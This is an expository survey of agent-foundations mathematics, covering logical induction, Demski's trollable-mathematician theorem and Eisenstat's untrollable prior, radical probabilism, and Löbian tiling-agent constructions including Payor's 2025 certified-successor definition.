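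A trader is a strategy that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, as a continuous function of the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

Many sentences are still unsettled on any given day, and the value of a trader's shares depends on how those sentences turn out. An assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence published so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all assignments plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and any computable sequence of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

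Suppose A and "not A" both have a price of $0.60 every day. A trader can sell one share of each and receive $1.20. In every plausible assignment exactly one of the two is true, so the trader owes exactly $1 and keeps $0.20. After 100 days it is $20 ahead, and its profits grow without limit. It therefore exploits the market without any information about what A means. To satisfy the continuity condition, the trader can make the number of shares it sells of each equal to the number of dollars by which the two prices together exceed $1. In this case it sells 0.2 shares of each, for a profit of $0.04 a day. If the prices added up to less than $1, a trader could profit by buying both.

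A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. A trader who buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30 spends $5. Once the process publishes "A or B", the twenty shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible assignment.

The criterion is much weaker than a ban on Dutch books. Someone who has computed the 87,653rd digit of π can win money from a logical inductor once, but this doesn't count as exploitation because the winnings are limited. A market can also be a logical inductor if A and "not A" each cost $0.60 for the first million days, as long as the prices are sensible afterward, because a trader's profit from the mistake is finite. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing all the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the market meets the criterion.

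### An algorithm that meets it

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a market no efficient trader can exploit. They do this by building one out of three parts.

1. The trading firm pools the traders. A program can list all the efficiently computable ones by running every possible program under every polynomial time limit. On day n the firm adds together the trades of the first n traders. It includes each trader many times, once for every whole-dollar budget, and scales down the trades of the kth trader with budget b by a factor of 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
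2. The budgeter shrinks a trader's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible assignment. Without budgets the pool could hide a winner: if one trader won $1,000 while another lost $1,000, the firm would break even.
3. The market maker looks at the firm's strategy and chooses prices at which it can make almost no money.

The market maker relies on Brouwer's theorem. Any list of prices for the finitely many sentences in which the firm trades can be adjusted by raising each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number the firm would sell, but stopping at $0 and $1. The firm's trades vary continuously with prices, so this adjustment is continuous and, by the theorem, leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it can't profit however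 the sentences turn out. For example, if the firm buys 0.7 − p shares of A at price p, the market maker sets the price at $0.70, and the firm buys nothing. If the firm buys one share of A at any price, the market maker sets the price at $1.

The algorithm finds these prices by trying one list of fractions after another until the firm's possible gain on day n is at most $1/2ⁿ. The firm therefore gains less than $1 in total. The scaled-down budgets add up to $2, so other traders' losses can offset at most $2 of any trader's profits. This means the kth trader with budget b always makes less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars, so no trader exploits the market.

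This bound also shows that the guarantee is weak in practice. The third trader on the list, with a budget of $5, can't make more than $768. But if the trader who makes $0.04 a day from the two prices of $0.60 is hundredth on the list, its limit with a budget of $1 is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, so the proof allows roughly 10³² days of mispricing. Each day's search for prices is also extremely slow. *Logical Induction* calls the running time "abysmal" but doesn't give a figure, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions.

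The algorithm learns only that particular sentences are true or false, for example that sentence 92,305 is true and sentence 8,517 is false. From this it arrives at sensible probabilities for all of arithmetic. Solomonoff's predictor also works from limited information, since it receives only 0s and 1s. One difference is that Solomonoff's predictor combines hypotheses that each predict the whole sequence, whereas a trader only needs to detect one kind of mistake in the combined prices.

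### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 desiderata from earlier work on logical uncertainty. They designed logical induction to meet only two of them: a program can compute the probabilities, and no one can run a Dutch book in practice. Ten more follow from the logical induction criterion. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some trader could exploit them.

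Every price must converge, because if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. For similar reasons, the limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense. They are also never 0 or 1 unless the theory proves or disproves the sentence. If the price of an unrefuted sentence sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5 and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but could buy any number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible assignment.

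The more striking theorems concern sentences that have not yet been proved. Suppose a fast program lists provable sentences whose proofs get longer so quickly that the nth takes far more than n days to appear. The probability of the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Likewise, if exactly one sentence in each triplet of a series is provably true, the probabilities in the nth triplet add up to nearly 1 by day n for large n, so the criterion implies inductive coherence.

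Where no pattern is available, the probabilities approach the observed frequency. For example, the probability that a digit of π is a 7 approaches 10 per cent if the digits are hard to predict. A trader has enough time on day n to compute the nth digit of π, so for those digits the probabilities approach the correct answers, 0 or 1. The paper's example therefore uses digits that a trader cannot compute in time, at positions given by the Ackermann function.

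Logical inductors are calibrated in a qualified sense. If a logical inductor gives about 80 per cent to infinitely many sentences from a suitable list, and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. But the proportion need not converge. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true if that cluster's unpredictable digit is even and all false if it is odd. The right probability for each sentence is 50 per cent. But after a true cluster of a million, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true, and if the next ten million are false, that falls to 10 per cent or less. A logical inductor's probabilities still approach 50 per cent on these sentences, although the proportion true so far is far from 50 per cent most of the time.

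Other theorems concern the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to statements about itself. It learns what its current probabilities are, with an error that shrinks to zero. For a sentence that is true exactly if its price on day n is below 80 cents, the inductor's price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on. This result requires the continuity condition. If traders could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any other, no price would balance the market, just as no forecast was accurate when the drivers' response to it jumped.

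A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. Its current probability for a sentence A is close to the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Roughly, its probability for A, given that it will later consider A more than 95 per cent likely, is at least 95 per cent. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because a reasoner shouldn't completely trust its future probabilities for sentences that refer to those same probabilities.

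For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor also assigns a probability on day n that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that no proof of a contradiction exists at any length stays below 1 even in the limit, because Peano arithmetic doesn't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

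If we add symbols to the language about which the theory proves nothing, and treat them as a sequence of unknown 0s and 1s, the limiting prices predict the sequence at least as well as Solomonoff's older predictor does, up to a constant factor. The converse fails because the prices give positive probability to the set of all consistent completions of Peano arithmetic, while Solomonoff's predictor gives that set zero probability.

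Of the other five desiderata, the algorithm cannot meet Hutter's learning condition, which is incompatible with computability and coherence in the limit. It also isn't efficient and doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about. "Logical Induction" describes it as unclear whether the algorithm gives sensible answers to questions about impossible situations and whether it lets old evidence support a newly invented theory.

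### Where the criterion came from

Garrabrant dates the decisive step to a walk to work in February 2016. He noticed that passing the Benford test and being coherent in the limit were both special cases of one requirement. A gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees each day's probabilities and chooses when to bet must not be able to win an unlimited amount. One type of gambler could beat a market that failed the test, and another type could beat a market that was incoherent in the limit. When he told his colleagues, Jessica Taylor was the first to point out that they could use continuity, as in the theory of reflective oracles. The same day, the two of them proved that there could be a market that no continuous gambler could beat. They spent the next six months tidying up the theory with their colleagues, but the first version already had nearly all the properties in the paper.

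By Garrabrant's account, the earlier constructions helped by leaving him with two exact requirements that a single idea had to explain. He says that a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test, from November 2015, was already fairly close to logical induction. But neither of the two original algorithms became the criterion or satisfies it, since each lacks a property that the other has. The idea of judging probabilities by whether someone can successfully bet against them is much older. The 2016 paper names Dutch book arguments as a key inspiration, describes Hacking's approach as similar in spirit, and credits both earlier work on learning from prediction markets and Scott Aaronson's case for bringing in computational complexity. One reader of Garrabrant's history said the market idea seemed to arrive as a non sequitur and asked how much the Dutch book theorems had mattered. The reply, which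 was only a prediction, was "somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important".

By then, I. J. Good's problem was 66 years old and Hacking's call for a weaker Dutch book condition was 49 years old. The betting idea alone had not been enough, which suggests that the two requirements mattered. However, few people had been looking for a solution. Garrabrant recalls that Demski was almost the only other person trying the same thing, though the detailed history comes only from Garrabrant, who wrote it two years later. Critch, a co-author who credits Garrabrant with the core idea, had not expected a solution of this kind for at least a decade.

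By the tests for toy existence proofs, logical induction replaced the earlier priors with a criterion that had many consequences nobody had built in, including self-trust. But the order of events doesn't fit the hoped-for route, because the criterion came a few hours before the algorithm that meets it.

### Later work and what is missing

LessWrong's index of posts on logical induction includes notes from September 2016 and Demski's *Market Logic* (November 2025). One of the early notes shows that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. Vanessa Kosoy generalised the theory in 2017 with tools from measure theory. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski connected the theory with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that a rational person may change their mind without conditioning on any definite evidence. A logical inductor does this whenever further thought changes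 its prices. Others have used logical inductors to study tiling, an agent's ability to approve successors that reason as it does.

The theory still lacks the short list of simple conditions that Critch marked with question marks in his table. The criterion is a single condition, but it refers to every efficient trader at once and doesn't specify how a reasoner should change a particular probability when a particular proof arrives. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in their abridged account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), that the algorithm's way of updating is "not very transparent", and they leave room for a more principled understanding of it. The criterion also has many solutions. Listing the traders in a different order can change the prices, and nothing in the theory favours one order over another.

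There are also no useful guarantees in finite time, and for some questions there can't be. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a price outside the margin after the calculated day. If the sentence is unprovable, its price settles below $1, so with a small enough margin we would eventually see such a price. But no program can decide provability in Peano arithmetic, so no program can calculate those days.

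The largest gap for agent foundations is the lack of a decision theory. The earlier program, which can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, could use a logical inductor to estimate what it would get in each case. If the inductor's prices imply that taking the $10 would yield nothing, the program takes the $5. A trader can correctly bet that the program would get $10 if it took the $10, but the program never takes it, so the bet is never tested and the mistake can last forever. Garrabrant described this problem in April 2017 as one of two major obstacles to basing a decision theory on logical inductors. Whether a program makes this mistake can depend on the arbitrary order of the traders.

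A new research programme started from that dependence in September 2026. If the order of the traders can make an agent repeatedly choose the $5, one could treat the order as part of the agent's preferences instead of giving the agent a separate utility function. The programme also includes an account of what an action is. A logical inductor connected to a machine would learn that some events happen exactly when it expects them to, and those events would count as its actions. These proposals have no theorems yet, and they rely on logical inductors, which are hard to approximate because they must withstand every efficient trader. One suggested remedy is to weaken the criterion so that an inductor has to withstand only traders with short descriptions.

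## The untrollable prior: an existence proof after an impossibility result

A logical inductor doesn't follow Bayes' rule, since its prices can change even when nobody has proved anything new. A more conventional reasoner would treat each new theorem as evidence, like the result of a coin toss, and update on it by Bayes' rule. In 2016 Abram Demski proved that whoever decides which theorems such a reasoner sees can manipulate its beliefs. Two years later Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids the problem without giving up Bayes' rule.

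### How to troll a mathematician

Suppose a reasoner assigns 50 per cent probability to a sentence A that nobody has proved or disproved. Ten other sentences, B₁ to B₁₀, are theorems of Peano arithmetic, but the reasoner hasn't seen their proofs and treats them as ten independent coin tosses. An adversary, called the troll, chooses which theorems to show the reasoner and in what order, but never shows it anything false.

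The troll holds back the proof of B₁ and instead proves that A implies B₁, which is also a theorem because anything implies a theorem. The reasoner had four equally likely cases and can now rule out the one where A is true and B₁ is false. A is true in one of the three remaining cases, so its probability falls to 33 per cent and its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2. After "A implies B₂" the odds are 1:4, and after all ten implications they are 1:1,024, a probability below 0.1 per cent.

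To reverse this, the troll finds twenty more unfamiliar theorems and shows that "not A" implies each of them. Each implication doubles the odds of A, which end at 1,024:1, a probability of 99.9 per cent. The troll can then push the odds down again, and every update is correct by Bayes' rule.

A single step of this kind is reasonable, but trolling consists of repeating it without end. For example, the Banach–Tarski theorem shows that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may sensibly become less confident of the axiom.

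### What Demski proved

The simplest version of the theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes four assumptions:

- A program can compute the reasoner's probabilities.
- The probabilities respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
- No theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 0.
- On seeing a proof of a theorem t, the reasoner conditions on t, so that the new probability of A is the old probability of "A and t" divided by that of t.

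For any sentence A with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can then use theorems to push A's probability as low or as high as it likes.

The proof depends on the troll always being able to find a theorem t whose probability given A is at most one half. If there were no such theorem, every theorem would have a probability above one half given A, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below one half. A program could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible. So the troll finds t and proves "A implies t". Conditioning on this keeps all the probability of "not A" but at most half the probability of A, so it at least halves the odds of A. The new probabilities satisfy the same assumptions, so the troll can repeat the step.

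Demski's own version has the reasoner condition on "t is provable" instead of t. He wanted a reasoner to take in new mathematics in a way its earlier self would endorse, and he thought this update would achieve that. The change helps only a little, because the troll can still control any sentence as long as the reasoner thinks both the sentence and its negation might be provable. Some sentences stay in that state forever. The troll can make their probabilities swing forever, as close to 0 and 1 as it likes, by adding extra theorems to any series of proofs.

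The troll can leave the reasoner almost certain today of a sentence that someone will refute tomorrow, so the problem matters even if one doesn't care about beliefs in sentences that nobody will ever settle. The troll also doesn't have to be a person. Demski was mainly worried about an agent whose own theorem prover happens to find proofs in a misleading order.

Predicting the troll may not protect a reasoner, even one with plenty of computing power. If it already gives the next theorem a probability of 99 per cent, seeing the proof hardly changes its beliefs, but small changes can add up. If the odds of A shrink by factors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, they never fall below 89 per cent of their starting value, but if the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the odds approach zero, even though each factor is closer to 1 than the last.

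*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (Demski, May 2016) shows that one simple troll defeats every reasoner of this kind. The troll goes through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and proves that A implies each one. The factors multiply to the probability, given A, that all the theorems are true. This probability must be zero, because no computable reasoner can give positive probability to the set of all consistent completions of Peano arithmetic. The troll may therefore be much less powerful than the reasoner it defeats.

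Someone at MIRI suggested a different diagnosis, that the reasoner was ignoring where its information came from. A person who sees ten red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether somebody picked them at random or was looking for red ones. Demski thought a reasoner might likewise protect itself by modelling how the troll chooses proofs, but in 2016 he didn't know how to do this.

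### Eisenstat's prior

Eisenstat's solution, which Demski published in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018, works as follows.

1. Give every sentence S a fixed probability μ(S) of being drawn. None of these probabilities is zero, and they add up to 1.
2. Draw sentences at random and write them in a list, discarding any that contradicts the list by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Continue forever.
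3. The prior probability of S is the chance that S appears somewhere in the list.
4. When someone proves a theorem, treat it as the next entry. The reasoner conditions on "entry number n is t", where n is the number of theorems it has now seen.

The first three steps are Demski's 2012 prior with a weaker test of consistency. A program can run this test with truth tables, but no program can check in general whether a sentence contradicts Peano arithmetic. Only the fourth step is new, and Demski wondered in print why he hadn't thought of it.

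After n theorems, the probability of S is the chance that S appears if the drawing continues. If the list doesn't yet settle S, the next entry is S with probability at least μ(S), because discarding other sentences can only improve its chances. So until S is settled, its probability never falls below μ(S), and for the same reason it never rises above 1 − μ(not S). For example, if S and its negation each have a 1 per cent chance of being drawn, the reasoner's belief in S stays between 1 and 99 per cent until the theorems settle S.

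In the earlier example, suppose A and "not A" each have a 10 per cent chance of being drawn, and each of the ten Bs and each of their negations has a 4 per cent chance. (The chance of drawing anything else is small enough to ignore.) At the start, A has a probability of 50 per cent and the Bs behave like independent coin tosses, as before. The troll then announces its ten implications. These rule out A only if the negation of some B is drawn before A, and each draw has a 10 per cent chance of being A. A's probability therefore falls to about 17.5 per cent, rather than to less than 0.1 per cent.

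Showing that a belief can't swing between the floor and the ceiling forever takes a further argument. Suppose the theorems never settle S. All but a finite collection of the other unsettled sentences are very unlikely to come up before S or its negation. After some point, the reasoner has seen every relation among the sentences in this collection that the theorems will ever establish, so later theorems barely change S's probability, and it converges. The limit depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it sees all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the limiting probabilities are coherent in Gaifman's sense.

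Eisenstat's prior satisfies the first three of the four assumptions, and the reasoner still updates by Bayes' rule. He dropped the assumption that the evidence is the truth, or the provability, of the theorem. A reasoner with the same prior who conditioned only on the truth of each theorem could still be trolled. Demski's theorem is therefore still correct, although the title he gave it is false.

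### What the prior lacks

The prior does better than a logical inductor in some respects and much worse in others.

| Property | Eisenstat's prior | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| A program can compute the probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Every change of belief follows Bayes' rule | Yes | No |
| Probabilities respect "and", "or" and "not" at all times | Yes | Only approximately |
| Beliefs converge, and are coherent in the limit | Yes | Yes |
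| The limit is the same for any order of theorems | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Learns to trust a reliable source of theorems before checking its proofs | No | Yes |
| Learns frequencies, as in the Benford test | No | Yes |
| Learns what its own probabilities are | Not shown | Yes |

The prior reflects only relations that follow from "and", "or" and "not". Conditioning on the first digits of a thousand Ackermann values would not systematically lead it to assign a probability of about 30 per cent to another value starting with 1.

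Its protection against trolls is also weak for most sentences. Since the numbers μ(S) add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a floor of 1 per cent or more. A reader pointed out that the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still swing across almost the whole range, though only a limited number of times. This is awkward in arithmetic, where infinitely many sentences may differ only in the number they mention, with no good reason to protect some better than others.

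The reasoner also doesn't do what the ball-pit remark recommended. Its model of where theorems come from never changes, so after a thousand implications aimed at A, it still expects the next theorem to be a random draw from μ.

### Attempts to build on it

Nine days after Demski's post, Alex Appel tried to add the missing kind of learning in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018). Propositional consistency is a rule that accepts some lists of sentences and rejects others. Appel proposed drawing many such rules at random, as programs with a time limit, and letting the reasoner discover which ones the theorems obey. The reasoner discards a rule that runs out of time, rejects the theorems so far, or rejects both a sentence and its negation as the next entry. If the surviving rules disagree about the next entry, the reasoner weights them by their prior probabilities.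 Such a reasoner might learn, for instance, that a certain program outputs only truths.

Appel described the expected properties as "handwaving" and soon found a gap. A sound rule can end up having to reject both a sentence and its negation. The reasoner then becomes nearly certain that a rule which has always held will one day fail. Appel suggested a repair but left its proof for later.

Hopes for the result were still high in 2018. In March, Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn talk for an AI safety reading group. He still considered logical induction the gold standard, but he expected further work in Eisenstat's direction to get more of the desirable properties from simple sampling processes. MIRI (2018) told its donors that the prior gave a Bayesian solution to one of the problems that had led researchers to non-Bayesian methods, and that it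 might lead to more such solutions. One reader drew the opposite lesson, and said the talk and one of Demski's essays had convinced them that a Bayesian approach can't work for a reasoner inside the world it reasons about.

In March 2020 Demski found an obstacle to richer learning. Suppose a reasoner can form hypotheses about the person showing it theorems, and comes to give a probability above one half to the hypothesis that this person is working through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and will assert nothing else. Suppose it also considers the speaker honest, so that it gives any sentence at least the probability that the speaker will ever assert it. Every theorem then immediately has a probability above one half, including those the speaker won't reach for a million years, and every refutable sentence has a probability below one half. A program could again use these probabilities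 to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. A computable reasoner with coherent beliefs therefore can't learn this simple fact about an honest speaker, so Eisenstat's fixed model of the source is not an easily corrected oversight.

### Radical probabilism

Five months later, in *Radical Probabilism*, Demski argued for giving up strict Bayesian updating. He divided the orthodox view into five assumptions: (1) a rational agent's beliefs change over time; (2) at any one time, they obey the laws of probability; (3) only observations change them; (4) the agent becomes certain of whatever it observes; and (5) observing E doesn't change any probability conditional on E. Together, these make Bayes' rule the only rational way to change one's beliefs. Richard Jeffrey, who began developing his alternative in the 1950s, kept only the first two.

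Dropping the requirement that evidence be certain gives a modest generalisation. Suppose a detective would be 90 per cent sure of a suspect's guilt if he had ducked behind a corner, and 20 per cent sure otherwise. If a glimpse leaves her 40 per cent confident that he ducked, her new probability that he is guilty is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20, or 48 per cent. Jeffrey also allowed changes in belief that follow no such formula, as when someone studies a surprising proof for a week and changes their mind.

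The well-known Dutch book argument against this freedom assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will update. An agent who hasn't done the thinking yet doesn't know what she will conclude, and the bookmaker may not know either. Jeffrey could therefore keep the general ban on Dutch books without requiring Bayes' rule. The ban still requires an agent's present probability to equal the probability she expects, on average, to have later, as a logical inductor's roughly does.

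In the version Demski takes from logical induction, beliefs must also settle down, as a logical inductor's prices do. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this even without a troll. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. Each toss doubles or halves the odds between the two hypotheses. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, which returns the agent to 50 per cent on each hypothesis, and the next toss always moves it to 33 or 67. A strict Bayesian who has ruled out a fair coin can never learn to give each toss less weight, as a sensible person eventually would.

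Demski mentions in passing that one can avoid trolling by conditioning on the order of theorems instead of their truth, which is Eisenstat's method. He suspects that all such solutions "will either be really dumb, or uncomputable", and Eisenstat's prior is computable. This is only a suspicion, though, and radical probabilism has its own large gap because it doesn't say where changes of belief should come from. Demski relies on logical induction for a detailed answer.

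The prior is best classed as isolated. Logical induction appeared more than a year before it, and radical probabilism is older still, so neither can be said to have replaced it. The only construction known to have built on it is Appel's, which is unfinished, and most later posts linking to Demski's talk are reviews, surveys and comments. But the prior did change what people believed possible. In 2016 it looked as if no computable reasoner could update on theorems by Bayes' rule and still reach stable beliefs. Eisenstat showed that one could, and the case against Bayesian updating on theorems then rested on how little such a reasoner can learn.

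## Tiling agents: constructions around Löb's theorem

Eisenstat's prior and logical induction both concern what a single reasoner should believe. An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to carry on its work, also has to judge whether its successor will pursue the same goals. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft paper about agents that approve successors like themselves, generation after generation. They called these agents "tiling agents" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

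The agents in the paper take an action only if they can prove that it serves their goal. Building a successor is an action too, so an agent needs a proof that the successor will act well. The agent can read the successor's program and see that it also acts only on proofs in the same formal system, but this is not enough to give the agent the proof it needs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

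### The obstacle, line by line

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) borrows a simple version of the problem. A program has to answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. Its designer wants it and every later program in the chain to accept the chocolate.

Call a program good if every chain of programs that starts with it, each accepting the next as its successor, contains only programs that accept the chocolate. Let Bot be a program that accepts the chocolate and accepts Y as its successor exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that Y is good. The obstacle appears when someone offers Bot a copy of itself.

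1. Bot accepts the copy only if Peano arithmetic proves that Bot is good. Suppose it does.
2. A good program accepts only good programs. Peano arithmetic therefore proves, for any Y, that if Bot accepts Y, then Y is good.
3. Bot accepts Y exactly when "Y is good" is provable. So Peano arithmetic proves □(Y is good) → (Y is good).
4. Let Y be a program that refuses the chocolate. Peano arithmetic can prove that this Y is not good, so for this Y line 3 amounts to □(0 = 1) → (0 = 1).
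5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves 0 = 1.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that Bot is good, so Bot rejects its own copy. Yet Bot is good if everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic can conclude that Bot is good, but Bot cannot, because it reasons only within Peano arithmetic.

### Three workarounds

The first workaround gives each generation a weaker system than the last. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because it can conclude that whatever the successor proves is true. But after five generations the line reaches T₀, which can't approve another agent of this kind. Starting with a higher system only delays this, even if the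 numbering continues into the infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps. People also want successors to be more capable than their makers, but here each successor can prove less.

The second workaround is an infinite sequence of theories in which each one trusts the next. It needs a trick, because there is no last theory from which to build the others. In one version, Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that, if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, no number codes such a proof, and Peano arithmetic can check this for any particular n by examining the number. So each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, and the line of agents never ends.

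The theories are consistent because ZFC cannot prove its own consistency. It is therefore consistent to assume that some enormous number N encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Then the extra assumption in T_N adds nothing, so T_N is just Peano arithmetic, and the theories before it form an ordinary hierarchy with N levels.

Unfortunately, every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "some number codes a contradiction in ZFC", and suppose Peano arithmetic proved that every Tₙ proves C. Each Tₙ would then prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves C, and would therefore prove C by cases. If n codes a contradiction, C is true. If it doesn't, Tₙ can infer C from the fact that Tₙ₊₁ proves it. Peano arithmetic can formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves, without the supposition, that every Tₙ proves C.

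Such false beliefs can ruin an agent's plans. Suppose each generation can press a button or leave it to the next, and the goal is for someone to press it eventually. An agent using Tₙ knows that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone later will. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that someone will press the button and doesn't press it itself. Every generation reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

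The third workaround, Benya Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number, and a rule of limited trust: if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the statement is true of κ − 1. The rule is safe whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the rule has no effect, so the system's theorems are true of 0. If κ is 1, the rule adds only that fact, and the same reasoning covers each larger number in turn.

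A modified Bot accepts Y when the system proves that Y and the next κ generations after it will accept the chocolate. The system can prove the same of Bot, so Bot accepts its copy. If κ is 0, the proof only needs to show that Bot itself accepts the chocolate, which it does. If κ is larger, any Y that Bot accepts comes with a proof that Y and the κ generations after it will accept the chocolate. From this, the rule of limited trust lets the system conclude that Y and the κ − 1 generations after it will accept. Together with Bot's own acceptance, this covers Bot and the κ generations after it, as required. Since the argument holds for every value of κ, someone outside the system can conclude that the chain goes on accepting chocolate forever.

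The limitation is that the agent can never accept its successor's theorems exactly as stated, and its goal must be one it can count off in steps. For the button, the goal becomes that somebody presses it within κ generations. Because κ might be 0, the only action the agent can justify is pressing the button now. This avoids procrastination, but the agent can't wait even when waiting would be better.

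| Construction | Successor may use the same system | The line can go on for ever | The system proves only truths | Successor's theorems count as facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening systems | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Infinite descending sequence | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for κ − 1 |

### What the 2013 paper was for

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said that they used these techniques to show technical possibility, not as plausible designs for an AI. They also left open how to extend the approach to agents that reason with probabilities. Their constructions had some of the desired properties but no underlying criterion.

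Some readers expected more of the paper, and one argued at length on LessWrong that it mattered for AI safety only if its model was at least roughly right about the AI that people would actually build. He compared MIRI to a child psychologist who writes about raising children without ever having met any. Yudkowsky replied that the reader was judging the paper by a purpose it didn't have, and that his answer to most of what such a reader might want from a research agenda would be "This paper isn't supposed to do that." He also suspected that the reader would dismiss sixty years of AI research on the same grounds, and the reader confirmed this. A possibility proof doesn't have to resemble a real machine, but the exchange left open whether the obstacle it removes would arise in one.

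### Trust without prediction

The part of the paper that lasted best is its requirement that a theory of trust allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this the Vingean Principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that an author could not know exactly what a character much cleverer than himself would do. The agent has to reason from general facts about how its successor chooses, which is known as Vingean reflection. Deep Blue's programmers could similarly expect it to win without knowing its moves.

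The principle rules out some easy answers, such as assuming reflective oracles, which let agents foresee the output of any computation, including their own. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for applicants, Demski notes that these oracles would make trust simple but unrealistic.

Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling theorem for agents based on logical induction. His agent chooses 0 or 1 each day, and a known formula assigns a utility to the whole infinite sequence of choices, with later choices mattering less and less. Each day the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of both choices and takes the one with the higher estimate. Eisenstat showed that, as time goes on, the agent stops expecting any gain from letting a given efficient program make its choices for the next 100 days, or any other fixed number of days, even when utility is rescaled so that late choices still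 count. The proof extends the agent's trust in itself one day at a time, using a logical inductor's trust in its own future beliefs.

It requires the agent to expect as much from "whatever I choose" as from the best particular choice, even if its recent past had gone differently. Some environments violate this, such as one that predicts the agent's choice and penalises only that choice. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I choose" but one half from each particular choice.

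Eisenstat's theorem also avoids most of what makes tiling hard. The rival program can't respond to its surroundings or to the inductor's prices, because the proof requires the agent to work out the program's choices in advance. The number of days also can't grow with time. If it did, the agent might do best to keep following its plan, but it would have to trust itself at every step, and each day would add more steps.

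### Payor's change of definition

Payor returned to proofs in May 2025. He suspects that Bot fails because it looks for a single fixed-length proof that all future proofs, however long, are trustworthy. He asks instead for a proof that each new successor will come with its own proof of safety.

Call a program *certified* if it accepts the chocolate and every program it accepts is provably certified. Gödel's technique allows this definition to refer to itself because it does so only inside "provably". Let the new Bot accept Y exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that Y is certified. The new Bot is itself certified, because it accepts the chocolate and its rule only lets it accept programs that are provably certified. Peano arithmetic can carry out this one-line proof, so the new Bot accepts its own copy. It also accepts the original Bot and every successor that the original Bot would have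 accepted.

A commenter worried that a self-referential definition might have many solutions, and that agents using different ones would distrust each other. He withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

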